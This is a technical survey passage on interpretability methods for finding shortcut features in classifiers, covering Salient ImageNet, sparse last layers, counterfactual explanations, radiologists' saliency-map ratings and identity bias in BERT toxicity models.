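When an investigator reads features from a robust network, that network serves as a proxy for the model being inspected. Singla and colleagues say the investigator can then treat the features as attributes of the data, and not necessarily as part of the inspected model's representation.

The proxy can mislead in two ways. If a robust network recognises ducks partly by the water around them, while the standard network relies on the fine texture of their feathers, the investigator would wrongly report that the standard network uses water. The standard network might also rely on faint patterns that the robust network ignores, and the investigator would miss them. Moayeri and colleagues' results on backgrounds and Ilyas and colleagues' results on non-robust features make both mistakes plausible.

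Barlow's own results are consistent with a gap between the networks. It looked for groups of images that had an error rate at least ten percentage points above the class average and contained more than a fifth of the errors. With images grouped by their correct label and trees of only one question, it found such a group for 97.7% of classes in the robust network and 59.6% in the standard one. This may be because robust features describe their own network better. But a robust network also makes more errors, which makes it easier for a group to exceed the average by ten points. With trees of up to three questions, the two figures were almost equal.

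An experiment can show whether a finding from the robust network also holds for the standard network. The investigator changes the suspected feature in a range of new images, leaves the rest of each image alone, and checks whether the standard network's answers change. A change of similar size elsewhere in the image serves as a control. If only the change to the feature affects the answers, the standard network relies on that feature. This procedure can rule out features that the standard network does not use, but it cannot reveal features that the investigator did not find through the robust network.

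### Adding noise to a suspected cue

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, took this further step. They point out that Barlow finds nothing if a network classifies every image correctly by means of a shortcut, because there are no errors to explain. They therefore chose features by their contribution to the robust network's predictions. For feature $j$ and class $i$, the contribution is

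$$\bar r_j(i)\,w_{ij}$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the feature's average value over images that the robust network assigns to the class, and $w_{ij}$ is its weight in the class score. A feature with an average value of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the score on average.

Crowd workers judged whether each of the top five features for 232 ImageNet classes was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each of the 1,160 class-feature pairs, and the majority placed the feature outside the main object in 160 of them. At least one of these shortcut features appeared in 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were shortcuts.

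The workers had seen only five images for each feature, but Singla and Feizi wanted to mark the feature in 65 images. In a second study, workers compared the five of those 65 images with the highest activations to the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 shortcut features, most workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both groups.

Singla and Feizi then used the heatmaps to test standard networks. If $m$ is a heatmap with values between 0 and 1, and $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the altered image is

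$$x+\sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication of the noise by the heatmap, so the noise falls mostly on the highlighted region. With $\sigma=0.25$, the content remains recognisable. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the unaltered images in the class "drake" (a male duck). Noise on any of the shortcut regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on regions such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6.

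This is direct evidence about the standard network, but adding noise to the water does not remove the water. Water is often flat, and a standard network's gradient can be largest in flat regions, so the ResNet-50 might be sensitive to noise there without using water to recognise ducks. Replacing the water with grass would be a better test.

The same doubt applies to the wider results. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some shortcut feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 percentage points more than noise on some feature of the object. Each class has several pairs of shortcut and object features to compare, so some large differences could arise by chance. On average, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on shortcut regions as from noise on the objects. Singla and Feizi take this to mean that the networks do not distinguish between the two. But noise anywhere in the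 image might do similar damage, which a control with noise outside both regions could test.

Singla and Feizi note that their method might miss cues that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender or race. It may also miss cues beyond the top five features, since they found more shortcuts at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three.

### Decisions that depend on fewer features

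Even with readable features, it is hard to understand a class score that combines 2,048 of them. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a trained network's features but replaced its last layer with one that uses far fewer. They trained the new layer's weights $\beta$ with the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right)$$

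The squared term pulls a weight towards zero less strongly as the weight shrinks. The other term pulls equally hard at every size, so it sets many weights to exactly zero. On ImageNet, using only 20 to 30 features per class lowered accuracy from 74.03% to 72.24% for a standard ResNet-50 and from 61.23% to 59.99% for a robust one.

Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict the resulting model's behaviour. They showed crowd workers five features of a class and asked which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that class. They did not name the class, so the workers had to rely on the features. The workers chose correctly 63% of the time with the new layer and 36% with the original one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

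To find shortcuts, Wong and colleagues showed workers photographs from two classes that activated the same feature, and asked what the photographs had in common and whether that common element was part of the object. The answers suggested that a chain-link fence counted as evidence for "ballplayer" and water as evidence for "snorkel". Adding a fence or water to photographs by hand consistently changed the new layer's answer to the expected class. These edits change an image's content, so they test reliance on a cue more directly than noise does.

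The edits also changed the original layer's answers, but only in some cases. The proxy problem can therefore arise even between two models that share every feature, because they may weight them differently.

Singla and Feizi object that this approach cannot explain the failures of standard networks. That seems too strong, because Wong and colleagues also fitted the new layer to a standard network, and the photographs they showed to workers do not depend on readable gradients. But a standard network's feature visualisations are hard to interpret, so Wong and colleagues mainly present those from robust networks.

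They also found that more than 30% of the new layer's mistakes disappeared when they set a single feature to zero. They asked workers whether this feature was visible in the misclassified image, without telling them the correct or predicted class. Workers said yes for 71% of the images, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. Setting the feature to zero shows that the decision depends on it, and the workers' answers suggest that many of the errors involve patterns that are in the image.

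### Counterfactual images and borrowed features

A *counterfactual explanation* shows how an input would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. Given an image $x^\star$ and a new class $y'$, one looks for an image $x$ that minimises

$$r(x^\star,x)+\lambda\,\ell(f(x),y')$$

where $r$ measures the distance from the original and $\ell$ is the classifier's loss for the new class. An adversarial example can solve the same problem, so the choice of distance largely determines whether the result is informative.

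A two-pixel classifier with the score $x_1+10x_2$ illustrates this. It gives the image $(1,0)$ a score of 1, and we want the smallest change that lowers the score to 0. Let a change of $a$ in the first pixel and $b$ in the second have a squared distance of $a^2+cb^2$:

| Cost $c$ of changing the second pixel | Reduction in the first pixel | Reduction in the second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
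| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

Both changes bring the score to zero. The second change shows that a large change in the first pixel is enough, but it doesn't show that the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the second pixel.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* borrows its distance from a robust ResNet-50, called the backbone, in order to explain standard classifiers. An image generator $g$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture. The method builds a path of pictures from the original to a real example of the new class, such as from a cat to a dog, and adjusts the path to minimise

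$$E=\frac12\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k\frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\lVert h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $h_k$ is the output of the backbone's layer $k$, $w_k$ corrects for the layer's size, and $\delta t=1/T$ for a path of $T$ steps. Squaring the differences favours gradual change. If one feature with a weight of 1 changes by 1 over ten steps, a single jump gives a value of 5, while ten equal steps give 0.5.

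In the next phase, the end of the path can move. The method adds the classifier's loss for the new class at that end and repeatedly shortens the path so that it ends at the nearest picture the classifier assigns to the new class. The classifier therefore affects the result only through its predictions along the path and the loss at the end, while the backbone determines which changes count as small.

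For photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, this method and four others changed the classifier's answer in 92% to 98% of cases. They differed mainly in how natural the pictures looked. A further comparison separates the contribution of the backbone from that of the classifier. LPIPS measures the perceived distance from the original image, and alignment is the share of the change that follows the manifold as the robust features represent it:

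| Classifier being explained | Method | LPIPS | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Plain search with the generator | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Robust | Plain search with the generator | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Standard | Path using the robust backbone | 0.23 | 0.89 |

The standard classifier with a borrowed backbone scored better than a robust classifier without one. The study attributes the method's behaviour mainly to the backbone's geometry, whether or not the classifier is robust. The natural-looking pictures are therefore poor evidence that the standard classifier has learned natural features.

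The pictures contain some information about the classifier, because it assigns them to the new class. But many other changes would also alter its output, and the backbone and generator largely determine which one appears. The weight $\lambda$ affects the balance. When the study held $\lambda$ at 0.0001, only 37% of the final pictures remained in the new class, compared with 87% at 4, where the pictures also moved much further from the originals.

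A clearer test would use a classifier trained to rely on a planted shortcut. If the classifier recognised dogs by their collars, an informative method should add a collar to the cat and leave its face unchanged. The study does not report such a test. It applied the method to two other classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, and both times the method changed the ears, muzzle and fur. Both classifiers may use these features, or the backbone may cause these changes regardless of which features the classifier uses.

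The study used no human raters, and several of its measures rely on other robust networks, which may share the backbone's biases. According to the study, the distance is most trustworthy for images like those in the backbone's training data, ImageNet, but the experiments included close-up faces and plant leaves.

### Radiologists' ratings of saliency maps

Experts can judge whether a map highlights the right part of an image, but not whether the map is faithful to the model. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) asked six radiologists to rate loss-gradient maps for 100 images from each of three sets of medical scans. The scale ran from 0 (the highlighted areas had no relation to the disease) to 5 (the map clearly pointed to the disease).

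They compared a standard ResNet-50 with two adversarially trained versions. One used a single set of *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale a network's activations during training. The other used separate sets for clean and attacked images, which prevented most of the usual loss of accuracy. The average ratings were:

| Scans | Standard | Adversarial, one set of layers | Adversarial, two sets of layers |
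|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, but even the best averages fall between 2 (a doubtful, moderate relation) and 3 (a definite but partial one). In a smaller control, one radiologist rated maps from networks trained on chest X-rays with random noise added. These maps scored 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training, so training on altered images does not by itself explain the benefit.

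Han and colleagues conclude that adversarial training selects features close to those that experts find meaningful. The ratings support this only if the maps are faithful, meaning that they highlight what the network actually uses. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. A faithful map would highlight the label and score 0, while a map that always highlighted the lungs might score well and hide the network's reliance on the label.

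The knee scans are a more realistic example. The maps from the adversarial network with one set of layers often highlighted fluid in the joint, which can accompany a torn ligament but also has other causes. This contributed to their low score. But if the network used the fluid to detect tears, the maps had revealed a shortcut. One could test this by editing the fluid out of the scans and checking whether the diagnosis changed.

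Han and colleagues also tested the chest X-ray networks on 22,433 images from another institution. The adversarially trained network with two sets of layers did slightly worse than the standard one on three conditions, including an enlarged heart. This is a reason for caution, because a network that relied more on real signs of disease might be expected to cope better with the change of source, although differences in image brightness between the collections may explain the result. Han and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the maps help doctors make better diagnoses.

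### Debugging text classifiers

Wong and colleagues also applied their method to text, where a standard model's features can be easier to interpret because people can read the words that activate them. They fitted sparse last layers to two versions of BERT (a 2018 language model) that classify online comments as toxic or harmless. These experiments test the debugging method but don't test whether adversarial training makes a language model's features more readable.

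Earlier work had shown that the first version treated mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. With the sparse layer, identity words made up 27% of the words displayed for its toxicity features. Researchers had trained the second version to remove this bias. Its toxicity features no longer responded to identity words, but these made up 43% of the words displayed for the features that counted against toxicity.

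To confirm this, Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the second version, with its sparse layer, had labelled correctly. The label changed to harmless 74.4% of the time. With its original last layer, the model labelled 62.2% of the same altered comments harmless.

The second figure is the one relevant to the proxy problem, because it concerns the original model. However, Wong and colleagues selected the comments using the sparse layer, so the original model may have labelled some of them harmless before the change. In their examples, the sparse model's toxicity score fell only slightly, for example from 0.52 to 0.49, where the threshold is 0.5. Adding a neutral word to the same comments would show how many labels change only because the scores were close to the threshold.
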